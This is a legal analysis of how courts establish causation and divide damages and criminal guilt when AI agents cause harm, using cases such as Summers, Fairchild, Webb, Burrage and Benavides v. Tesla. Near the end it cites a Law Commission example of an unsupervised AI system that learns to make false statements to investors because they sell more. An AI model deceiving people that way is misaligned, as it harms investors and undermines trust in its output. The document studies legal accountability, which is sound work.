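In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet struck him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired that pellet, and since neither could, both were liable. The nearest AI case would involve two contractors whose agents share one access token. Both carelessly let their agents run deletion commands on a client's live server, and one command destroys the client's data. The log records the token but not which agent used it. Under *Summers*, each contractor would have to show that its agent did not run the command that destroyed the data.

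The rule in *Summers* applies only if both defendants were careless. If the client could show only that one of the two contractors had been careless, without knowing which, shifting the burden would force a careful company to prove its innocence. *Summers* also doesn't help with the pharmacy's reruns, because that dispute is about what a missing check would have done, not who acted.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy had given her cancer. About 200 companies might have made the drug, and she could not identify which one had. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

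Market-share liability works best when the products are interchangeable, as the drug was. Most AI models are not interchangeable, since one version may fail far more often than another. The closest case would be one in which several companies host identical copies of an openly published model with a known fault, and the victim cannot tell which copy gave the harmful answer. A host with 20% of the traffic would pay 20% of the damages. Even then, a host that had added a good filter could object that its copy was safer.

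English law's main exception to the but-for test comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. A single fibre might have started the disease, and scientists could not tell which employer it came from. Every employer would have escaped liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this could be unfair to an employer that had not caused the disease, but thought it worse to leave the victim without compensation.

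According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks the "scientific impossibility" of proving what a black-box system would otherwise have done might lead a court to treat causation differently. But *Fairchild* applies only under conditions that most claimants in AI cases would struggle to meet. Lord Hoffmann said in a later asbestos case that the possible causes must have operated in the same way. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after hospital staff carelessly gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords refused to treat the added risk as proof that the oxygen had caused it. *Wilsher* resembles a dispute over whether harm came from a badly trained model, a missing dose check or a mistake in the pharmacy's records. *Fairchild* would fit better if several clinics had carelessly supplied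 the same kind of false data to one model and nobody could tell whose data had produced its bad advice.

Courts keep these three rules narrow because each can make a defendant pay for harm it did not cause. In *Summers*, one hunter was certainly held liable for an injury he did not cause. Dividing liability by market share may correct such errors over thousands of similar claims, since each company eventually pays for about as much harm as it caused, but it cannot correct them in a single accident.

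The *Fairchild* rule could lead to the largest errors. In *Sienkiewicz*, the Supreme Court held the employer, Greif, liable although it had increased a worker's risk of mesothelioma by only 18%. If the same rule applied to the pharmacy's application, and leaving out a safeguard raised overdoses by 20%, from 30 to 36 in 100, the maker could be liable despite an 83% chance that the overdose would have happened anyway. Almost every missing safeguard increases some risk, so applying the rule generally would nearly abolish proof of causation. Judges had already narrowly rejected extending a similar principle to all medical negligence, according to the House of Lords' decision in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006). Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* quotes Lord Nicholls's warning in *Fairchild* that courts should relax the ordinary test only with "considerable restraint".

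### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Articles 9 and 10 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), set out more systematic rules on proof.

Suppose a family asks an AI product to sort its photographs and the product deletes them. Private data are covered, so the family sues the manufacturer. Under Article 9, the family must present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The manufacturer can obtain evidence from the family in a similar way. The court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential.

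Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but then lists situations in which the court must presume part of the case.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes | In the family's case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence | Defect | The manufacturer withholds the agent's log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The product lacks a legally required protection against data loss |
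| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The product deletes photographs when asked to sort them |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The product has a fault that makes it delete files |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The model is too complex for the family's expert to explain |

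The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, the manufacturer might use the log to show that a family member had told the agent to delete everything.

The presumption for obvious malfunctions suits this family, because anyone can see that a system asked to sort photographs has malfunctioned if it deletes them, even without understanding language models. The manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built in, so the family does not need to work out which component failed.

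The presumption for excessive difficulty may give claimants only limited help, because they must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a term the directive does not define. If "likely" means more than 50%, a claimant who can show this has already met the ordinary standard of proof in many countries. The presumption would help much more if a court accepted a lower figure, such as exactly 50%, as in the pharmacy example.

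Article 9 also has gaps. It applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it does not clearly penalise a manufacturer for never having kept a log. It also binds only the parties to the lawsuit, but a tool provider that nobody has sued may hold the decisive record.

Businesses cannot use these rules to claim for their own losses, and they do not cover claims that a deployer was careless. The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022 and since withdrawn, would have helped with both. A draft text from the Council of the EU describes the directive as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof.

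The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output had caused the damage. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by a deployer's careless use of an agent must therefore rely on national rules of proof.

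### Requiring companies to keep a trail

Generous presumptions would matter less if there were evidence of which component caused the harm. Srinivasan argues that regulators should require a record each time one AI agent hands work to another. The record would include which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a record of a harmful step is little use if nobody can connect the agent to a company.

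Suppose the pharmacy's agent has one company's agent read the prescription and another company's agent calculate the dose. If the record shows that the reading agent passed on 5 milligrams and the dose agent returned 50, the patient knows where the error began. Without the record, each company can blame the other. Developers already have common formats for tracing what agents do and for letting different companies' agents communicate, Srinivasan notes, but they have no legal duty to use them.

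Such a trail could locate the tenfold error but not prove that a different dose agent would have avoided it. Du and Chen's system, for example, keeps a signed record but still needs replays to test what would have happened otherwise. A claimant may also need the model version that was running at the time, but a duty to keep logs does not require the developer to keep that version available.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring, as well as safety components of some regulated products. A coding agent such as Cursor's would not normally count as high-risk. The Act also does not create a shared identifier that follows a task from one company's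 agent to the next.

These duties do not yet apply. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the Act's general start date, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Companies object to compulsory logging partly because of its cost. A long task can involve thousands of steps, many of which retrieve documents or images, and a small developer would have to store and protect all of that data. Recording only the handoffs between companies and the actions that are hard to reverse would cost much less, and would preserve much of the evidence a court needs to determine which company's component caused the harm.

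Privacy is a more difficult objection. A pharmacy agent's log contains patients' medical details, and a coding agent's may contain passwords. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers points out that data protection law limits how long companies can store personal data. But victims may need the logs for years, because the Product Liability Directive gives them three years to sue, starting only when they know or should know of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. A company could obey the AI Act, delete its logs after six months and have nothing to disclose when the claim arrives. Regulators could reduce the conflict by requiring longer storage only after a reported accident, although some injuries are discovered only after the logs would have been deleted.

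Trade secrets are a weaker reason not to keep records, because a company can keep a log without publishing it. They become a problem when a claimant asks to see a developer's standing instructions or test results, particularly if another defendant is a competitor. Article 9 allows a court to limit access to the parties' lawyers and experts. That protects the secret reasonably well, but the claimant then has to pay for an expert who can understand the material.

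## Dividing the damages among those found liable

After a claimant has proved its case against several companies, the court has to decide how much each of them pays. Yes-or-no tests for causation cannot determine these shares. If four failings were each necessary for a loss, then under these tests each caused the whole loss, yet courts assign percentages that add up to 100.

### Where the percentages come from

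In the United States, the percentages come mainly from comparing fault. For much of the country's history, courts had no need to compare it, because a claimant who had been even 1% careless recovered nothing. They took that rule from an English case, *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). In 2019 only four states and the District of Columbia still had it, according to *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020). Twelve states reduced the damages by the claimant's percentage of fault, however high. In 23 others the claimant recovered nothing if its share exceeded 50%, and in ten it recovered nothing if its share was 50% or more. South Dakota let a claimant recover only if its own negligence was slight.

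These rules set the consequences of a percentage but not how jurors should choose it. The American Law Institute (2000) devoted a separate volume of its third *Restatement* to apportionment, and § 8 lists two kinds of factor. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew of the danger, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. That strength is a matter of judgement, and the *Restatement* mentions how remote the conduct was, when it happened, and how well the harm matched the risks it had created.

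Jurors can apply such factors very differently. Votruba asked people to divide responsibility for the same car accident among the defendant, the claimant and outside factors, and the defendant's share varied widely. People also preferred multiples of ten, which matters in states where 49% and 50% lead to opposite results, because jurors are likely to choose 50.

English judges divide damages in two stages. They first reduce the damages for the victim's own carelessness, under a 1945 Act. A defendant that then pays more than its share can recover a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Under section 2, the court sets the amount it finds "just and equitable", taking into account the extent of each person's responsibility for the damage. The court can excuse a party from contributing or make it reimburse the whole sum.

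According to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*, the Court of Appeal limited that discretion in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International*, holding that factors which did not help cause the damage should play only a small part. For example, a tool provider might deserve criticism for destroying its logs after an accident, but doing so did not cause the accident. English judges also seem to favour round numbers. The Law Gazette describes an unsuccessful appeal against a 75% and 25% division after a head-on collision.

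### A ruined crop worth $1 million

Suppose a grower uses an AI agent to run the heating in its greenhouses. On a freezing night the agent turns the heating off, and a crop worth $1 million dies. There were four failings, and correcting any one would have saved the crop:

- The developer released a model that often confused units of temperature.
- The deployer left out a low-temperature alarm, although two customers had already reported near misses.
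- The tool provider, a weather service, sent an old forecast without marking it as old.
- The grower never installed the backup thermostat that the instructions called for.

A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer, 10% to the weather service and 20% to the grower. The deployer's share is the largest because it knew of the danger. In most states the grower's damages fall to $800,000. In Virginia, which kept the old rule, the grower would probably get nothing.

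If everyone can pay, the developer ultimately pays $200,000, the deployer $500,000 and the weather service $100,000. The form of liability then affects only how hard it is for the grower to collect. If the deployer is insolvent, someone else must bear its $500,000 share.

Under joint and several liability, the grower can collect the full $800,000 from either solvent company. That company can then require the other to cover part of the missing $500,000, normally in proportion to fault, which here is two to one. Under several liability, each company owes only its own percentage, so the grower loses the deployer's share. Some states divide the missing share among everyone at fault, including the claimant.

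| Deployer insolvent | Joint and several | Missing share spread over all | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $533,333 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Weather service pays | $266,667 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Grower receives | $800,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Grower's own loss | $200,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |

American states have no common rule on joint and several liability. Texas, for instance, generally reserves it for defendants with more than 50% of the responsibility, so in this case it would apply to nobody. England normally applies it to everyone liable for the same damage, and the European directive and some of the American bills also impose it.

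Companies with small shares of the fault object that joint and several liability can make them pay out of proportion to it. If the developer also became insolvent, the weather service would have to pay $800,000 for 10% of the fault. The usual answer is that the weather service's failing was necessary for the whole loss, and the 10% only compares its fault with that of others. Barker and Steele, in *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, find no good general ethical argument for limiting each defendant to its share. They also reject the popular idea that such a limit follows from the rule that reduces a careless victim's damages.

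I find their position convincing when the victim did nothing wrong. The grower has a weaker case because it was twice as much at fault as the weather service but bears none of the missing $500,000. Spreading that sum over everyone at fault seems fairer here, and it gives the same result as joint and several liability whenever the victim was blameless.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A 2025 verdict divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla, which made the Autopilot system, and George McGee, the driver using it. McGee was looking for his phone when his Tesla went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour in April 2019. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

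The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together, those sums are 33% of about $129 million. Florida uses several liability in negligence cases, so Tesla did not owe McGee's 67%. Under joint and several liability, the two blameless victims could have recovered from Tesla whatever McGee could not pay.

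The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the total compensatory damages, although it was only one-third responsible.

In August 2025, Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her as finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where business groups filed a brief in July opposing what they called a duty to adopt non-standard features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

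The percentages may also affect the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the award only if the court tripled Tesla's 33% share of the compensation, which gives about $128 million. Tripling the full compensation gives $387 million, more than the punitive award.

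### When causation can do part of the work

Causation can decide some of the division if one failing alone caused part of the damage. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) illustrates this with *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the badly maintained forecourt of her employer, Barclays. Doctors then carelessly advised an amputation above the knee. Barclays settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

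The Court of Appeal first separated the £53,945 that the fall alone had cost from the £112,008 that the amputation added. Only the bank had caused the first loss, so it bore all of it. The bank and the trust had both caused the second, and the court assigned 25% of it to the bank and 75% to the trust because the doctors were much more to blame. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. The *Restatement* also recommends dividing damages by causation as far as possible, then dividing what is left by responsibility.

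A court could use this method when an agent deletes data and the cloud host then makes the backups look unavailable. The host would share only the cost of the additional delay.

Ferey and Dehez derive two limits from this way of thinking. No group of wrongdoers should pay less than the damage it would have done without the others, or more than the damage it added to what the others would have done. In *Webb*, the bank should therefore bear at least £53,945, and the trust at most £112,008. In the greenhouse case, however, any division of the million would satisfy both limits, because none of the four failings would have done any damage alone and each added the whole million.

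### The Shapley value

We need a formula to get exact shares from causation. One option is to compare how likely each party's conduct made the harm. In an example that Kaiserman corrected in *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives causal contributions of about 0.82 and 0.18.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is based on every possible order in which the parties' failings could be added one at a time. In each order, one failing turns a harmless situation into a harmful one. A party's share of the damages is the proportion of orders in which its failing does so.

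We can try this on the agent that paid £80,000 to a fraudster because either of two services' false replies was enough. Suppose the application's maker had also carelessly left out an approval step that would have stopped the payment. Write N for that omission, and A and B for the false replies from the directory and the checking service:

P = N and (A or B)

| Order in which the failings join | Failing that completes the harm |
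|---|---|
| N, A, B | A |
| N, B, A | B |
| A, N, B | N |
| B, N, A | N |
| A, B, N | N |
| B, A, N | N |

The omission completes the harm in four of the six orders, so the maker's share is 2/3, or £53,333. Each service's share is 1/6, or £13,333. Listing the orders becomes tedious with more parties, but a formula gives the same result:

share of party i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

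Here n is the number of parties, S is any group that includes party i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the damage the group would have done without the others. For the directory, only the group of N and A makes a difference, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) obtains the same fractions for three firms that poison a salmon pond. Seventy-five units of the chemical are lethal. One firm discharges 50 units, and the other two discharge 30 each. Under the but-for test, the largest polluter would pay all the damages. Under the Shapley value, the two smaller polluters also pay a share, and both are causes under the NESS test.

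Degrees of responsibility are different again, at 1 for the maker and 1/2 for each service. If we scaled them to total 1, the maker would pay £40,000, £13,333 less than under the Shapley value. Both calculations start from the same facts, so we have to choose between them by deciding what makes a division fair.

Supporters of the Shapley value can be specific about that. It is the only rule with four properties, which Ferey and Dehez compare with tort law:

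- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- A party that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Parties with identical causal roles pay the same.
- Dividing two separate losses one by one gives the same totals as dividing them together.

The first, second and fourth fit the law well. The third does not, because under § 8 jurors are to distinguish between parties that knew of a danger and parties that did not, even if their causal roles were identical. In the greenhouse case, each party would pay 25% under the Shapley value, whereas the jury assigned 10% to the weather service and 50% to the deployer, which had ignored two warnings.

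Ferey and Dehez deal with this by letting the judge give each party a weight for its fault. They show that the result in *Webb* is a weighted Shapley value. But in cases like *Webb*, every division within their two limits matches some set of weights, so the judge's choice of weights determines the division. For the greenhouse, weights of 20, 50, 10 and 20 give shares of 20%, 50%, 10% and 20%.

### Why courts do without the formula

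The legal standards require a judgement about responsibility, and fault is a large part of that judgement. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court declined to prescribe a formula for what one of many offenders owed a victim in restitution.

Evidence is another obstacle. With four failings, a court would need to know what would have happened under each of the 15 possible combinations. It might work that out from a log and a series of reruns for an approval step or a false reply, but hardly for a model that nobody trained.

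The answer also depends on who counts as one party. If a single company owned both the directory and the checking service, the formula would treat its two false replies as one contribution, leaving two necessary parties with half each. The maker's bill would drop from £53,333 to £40,000, and the tool company's would rise from £26,667 to £40,000, although the agent had done the same thing. A company could therefore save money by running each service through its own subsidiary. The experiment that split an AI into two parts suggests that juries are open to this problem too, but a jury can at least notice what the company has done.

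How damages are divided also affects deterrence. *Comparative Causation*, an economic study of dividing losses by causal contribution regardless of fault, finds that such a rule has limits as a way to encourage care. Ferey and Dehez accept that fair shares and good incentives can conflict. Under some conditions, the best incentives would require each wrongdoer to pay for all the damage it could have prevented. In *Webb*, the bank would pay £165,953 and the trust £112,008, together far more than Mrs Webb lost.

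Courts would still gain something from a formula. Votruba's participants disagreed widely about a single car accident, and companies that cannot predict their shares will find it harder to settle. A formula would narrow the range, and each side would have to state which combinations of failings it thinks were harmful. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark, which seems right for cases like the payment, where some failings were redundant and the parties were about equally careless. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* proposes it for companies that fixed prices together. This use is promising because all of them broke the law and economists can try to estimate what prices would have been without each one.

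### How contracts change who pays

Companies in a supply chain often agree in advance who will bear which losses, and these agreements can change the split a court sets. They may include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else for a claim, or a liability cap, which limits how much one party can owe another. The 1978 Act leaves indemnities in force, along with express terms that regulate or exclude contribution.

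Suppose the greenhouse agent makes the opposite mistake and overheats a boiler, starting a fire that destroys a neighbour's barn worth $1 million. The percentages are the same as before, English law applies and everyone can pay. The neighbour was not careless and collects the whole sum from the deployer, which then claims contributions. But the deployer had promised to indemnify the developer, and had agreed to cap the weather service's total liability to it at $20,000, including contributions.

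| Who bears the loss | By fault alone | With the indemnity | With the indemnity and the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Deployer | $500,000 | $700,000 | $780,000 |
| Weather service | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Grower | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The neighbour receives $1 million in every column because these terms don't bind it. It never agreed to them and got nothing in return, and if they did bind it, any two companies could abolish their liability to strangers by signing a contract with each other. The neighbour could therefore sue the weather service for the full amount instead. The weather service could then recover $900,000 from the others but would have to bear its own $100,000 share, because the cap limits what the deployer can claim from it and doesn't entitle it to reimbursement.

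If the deployer is insolvent, the developer has to pay the neighbour and will recover little or nothing under the indemnity. A careful developer would therefore require its customers to carry insurance.

A cap in the victim's own contract works differently. If the grower in the example of the ruined crop and the insolvent deployer had accepted a $50,000 cap in the weather service's terms, it could recover no more than that from the weather service, but it could still claim its full $800,000 from the developer. Under section 2(3) of the 1978 Act, the developer could not obtain a larger contribution from the weather service than the grower could have recovered. It would therefore get $50,000 and bear $750,000, compared with $533,333 without the cap. The cap would leave the developer $216,667 worse off, even though it may never have seen the contract.

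English law restricts these terms. A business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury that it causes by negligence, and other exclusions of negligence must generally be reasonable. A cap on financial loss will often be reasonable between companies of similar size. If PocketOS sued Railway, a valid cap in Railway's terms could therefore determine how much PocketOS received, whatever percentages a court chose. The cap would not bind a rental business that had no contract with Railway, though that business would still have to show that Railway owed it a duty of care.

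## Causation in criminal cases

A criminal court cannot divide guilt between parties the way a civil court can divide damages, for example by making one company pay 10% of a loss and another 50%. If two people each caused a death, each can be guilty of the whole offence, and the difference in their roles affects only the charge or the sentence.

A prosecutor also has to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, not merely show that it is probable. Most serious offences require a guilty mind too, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that the relevant knowledge is the defendant's, not anything the AI system "knew".

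*R v Broughton* (2020) shows how much the standard of proof can matter. A man gave his girlfriend a drug at a music festival and failed to get help when she became seriously ill, and she died. An expert thought that prompt treatment would have given her a 90% chance of survival, which would easily prove causation in a civil claim. But the Court of Appeal quashed the man's manslaughter conviction because a jury could not be sure that she would have lived.

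In the pharmacy example, adding the missing dose check stopped the overdose in 85 of 100 tests. If the patient had died, that evidence would probably not support a conviction in England, although it would be enough in a civil claim.

### The Model Penal Code

Many states have taken parts of their criminal law from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Section 2.03 of the Code starts with the but-for test, then limits which harms a defendant can be held responsible for, depending on the state of mind the offence requires.

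| State of mind the offence requires | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Harm the defendant intended or expected |
| Recklessness | Harm within the risk the defendant knew about |
| Negligence | Harm within the risk the defendant should have known about |
| None | Harm that was a probable consequence of the conduct |

The first three limits have exceptions. A defendant is still liable if the actual harm differs from the expected harm only in whose body or property was harmed, or in being less serious. Harm of the same kind as expected also counts if it was not "too remote or accidental" to bear fairly on the defendant's guilt.

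Suppose a user tells an agent to wipe a competitor's server, and it wipes another company's by mistake. The user has still caused the damage purposely, because the actual harm differs from the intended harm only in who the victim is. If the user had asked for a routine backup and the agent had wiped the server instead, there would be no criminal purpose to carry over to the victim.

The rule in the last row would limit a law that punished companies regardless of fault. If an agent deletes live data in one run out of 50, deletion is a foreseeable consequence of running it once, but hardly a probable one. To punish a company for that deletion, lawmakers in a state that followed § 2.03 would have to write a different causal rule into the offence.

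### Burrage and the open question about sufficient causes

The leading American case on factual causation in criminal law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Quimbee's *Burrage v. United States* recounts that Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who had already smoked marijuana and injected oxycodone that day. Banka injected the heroin several times and died of an overdose. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant sold.

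Two medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and that the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable doubt. Justice Scalia also objected that a contributing-cause test would leave juries guessing how much a drug had to increase the risk of death.

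The causation rule in *Burrage* is stricter than the tort rules that help victims of several wrongdoers. A prosecutor who can show only that a badly trained model was one of several contributors to a death would fail under any statute worded like the one in *Burrage*.

The Court limited its ruling to drugs that were not an "independently sufficient cause" of death. It mentioned the textbook case in which two people, acting separately, fatally stab and shoot a victim at the same moment. Some courts treat both attackers as causes. The justices neither accepted nor rejected that rule, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

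The gap matters less when the defendants meant to do harm. If two saboteurs separately order their agents to wipe the same server, and either command would have been enough, a prosecutor can charge both with attempt and avoid the causal problem. But attempt generally requires intent. If two companies recklessly run agents that each send the same patient a fatal dose, neither has attempted to kill anyone, so the court would have to answer the question that *Burrage* left open.

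### Free choices and defensive reactions

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. The law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions, so Kennedy had not caused Bosque to take the drug. A tort court might instead have asked whether an overdose was among the risks of supplying heroin.

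Under the reasoning in *Kennedy*, a company whose chatbot accurately describes a dangerous drug does not cause the death of an adult who decides to take it. The Lords distinguished such adults from people who act under pressure, by mistake or because someone has deceived them. A user who relied on a chatbot's false assurance that a dose was safe would not have made an informed choice, so the company could not invoke *Kennedy*.

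In *R v Pagett* (1983), David Pagett held a 16-year-old girl, Gail Kinchen, in front of him while he fired at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction, ruling that a reasonable act of self-defence does not break the chain of causation. It also ruled that his conduct did not have to be the only or main cause of her death, provided that it contributed significantly.

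The same reasoning should apply to automated defences. Suppose a criminal attacks a hospital's network and the hospital's security agent disconnects the infected machines, including one keeping a patient alive. The criminal cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent's reasonable response to the attack.

Parliament can also create offences to which *Kennedy* does not apply. In *Empress Car Co v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a stranger opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had "caused" the pollution, because vandalism of this sort is an ordinary fact of life. The offence required no guilty mind. In *Kennedy*, the Lords refused to extend this broad idea of causation to manslaughter.

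### Who could be guilty when an AI performs the act

Suppose the patient in the pharmacy example dies. The deployer left out the dose check even though two pharmacies had reported near misses, and the user is a pharmacist who wanted the right dose. A prosecutor has four possible routes to a conviction.

**Using an innocent agent.** A person can commit a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's young son gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder. An AI agent is not a person, so a court might prefer to call it a tool. Someone who orders it to commit a crime can be guilty whether the court treats it as an innocent agent or a tool. Both explanations require a human with a guilty mind, but the pharmacist asked for a lawful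 result and neither company wanted a death.

**Complicity** covers people who help or encourage another person's crime. The prosecutor does not usually have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help, so causation is easier to prove than it is for a main offender, but the mental requirement is stricter. English law requires an intention to assist or encourage, and the Model Penal Code requires a purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. In this case, the AI agent cannot commit a crime for anyone to assist, and nobody meant to help a human criminal.

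The most realistic route to a conviction is a charge based on recklessness or gross negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death can be guilty of manslaughter. In England, prosecutors can charge gross negligence manslaughter if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, the risk of death was serious and obvious, and the breach was bad enough to deserve punishment. A manager at the deployer who read about the near misses and still released the application without a check would risk conviction under either law.

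An English developer that had never tested its model on prescriptions might escape conviction because of its own ignorance. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he later died of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, rather than from what she would have learned by examining him properly. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that the developer had already received warning signs.

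**Corporate liability.** A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute a person's state of mind to it. English courts traditionally required the offender to be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". A 2023 Act allowed a company to be convicted of economic crimes such as fraud if a senior manager committed the offence, and the government later proposed extending that rule to other crimes. American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that any employee committed at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, so even the American rule requires a human who committed the crime.

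The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised. The system starts making false statements because it has learned that they sell more investments. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew a statement was false, or was aware that it might be false and unreasonably took that risk. If nobody at the company read the messages or had reason to expect false statements, there may be no crime.

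England's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 avoids part of this problem. A company can be guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach, but prosecutors do not have to convict any one of them.

| Route | Developer | Deployer that ignored reports | Pharmacist who wanted the right dose |
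|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agent | No intention to harm | No intention to harm | No intention to harm |
| Complicity | No intention to assist a crime | No intention to assist a crime | No intention to assist a crime |
| Recklessness or gross negligence | Unlikely without earlier warnings | Strongest case, against a manager who knew | Possible if the error was obvious and the pharmacist ignored it |
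| Corporate liability | Depends on what its staff knew or how managers ran testing | Strong if senior managers decided to omit the check | Applies to the pharmacy company, if its managers were at fault |

The prosecutor would still have to prove causation. A different safeguard, such as holding every unusually large dose until a second pharmacist approved it, might provide better evidence than the dose check.

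### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Vasquez was looking down for most of that time.

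The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the immediate cause, but it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. This was quite strong evidence that Uber's decision to switch off the braking contributed to her death.

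In March 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. No Uber manager or engineer faced charges either. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and prosecutors alleged that she had been streaming a television show, which her lawyers disputed. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

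The case shows why the person nearest to the machine is the easiest to charge. Vasquez had one clear task, and a camera recorded her failing to do it. The decisions about braking and supervision involved many people, and a prosecutor would have had to find one whose personal conduct was bad enough to be criminal, or attribute the failing to the company. No court tried Uber, so the case did not establish any rule about companies.

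### Paroline and the division of a loss

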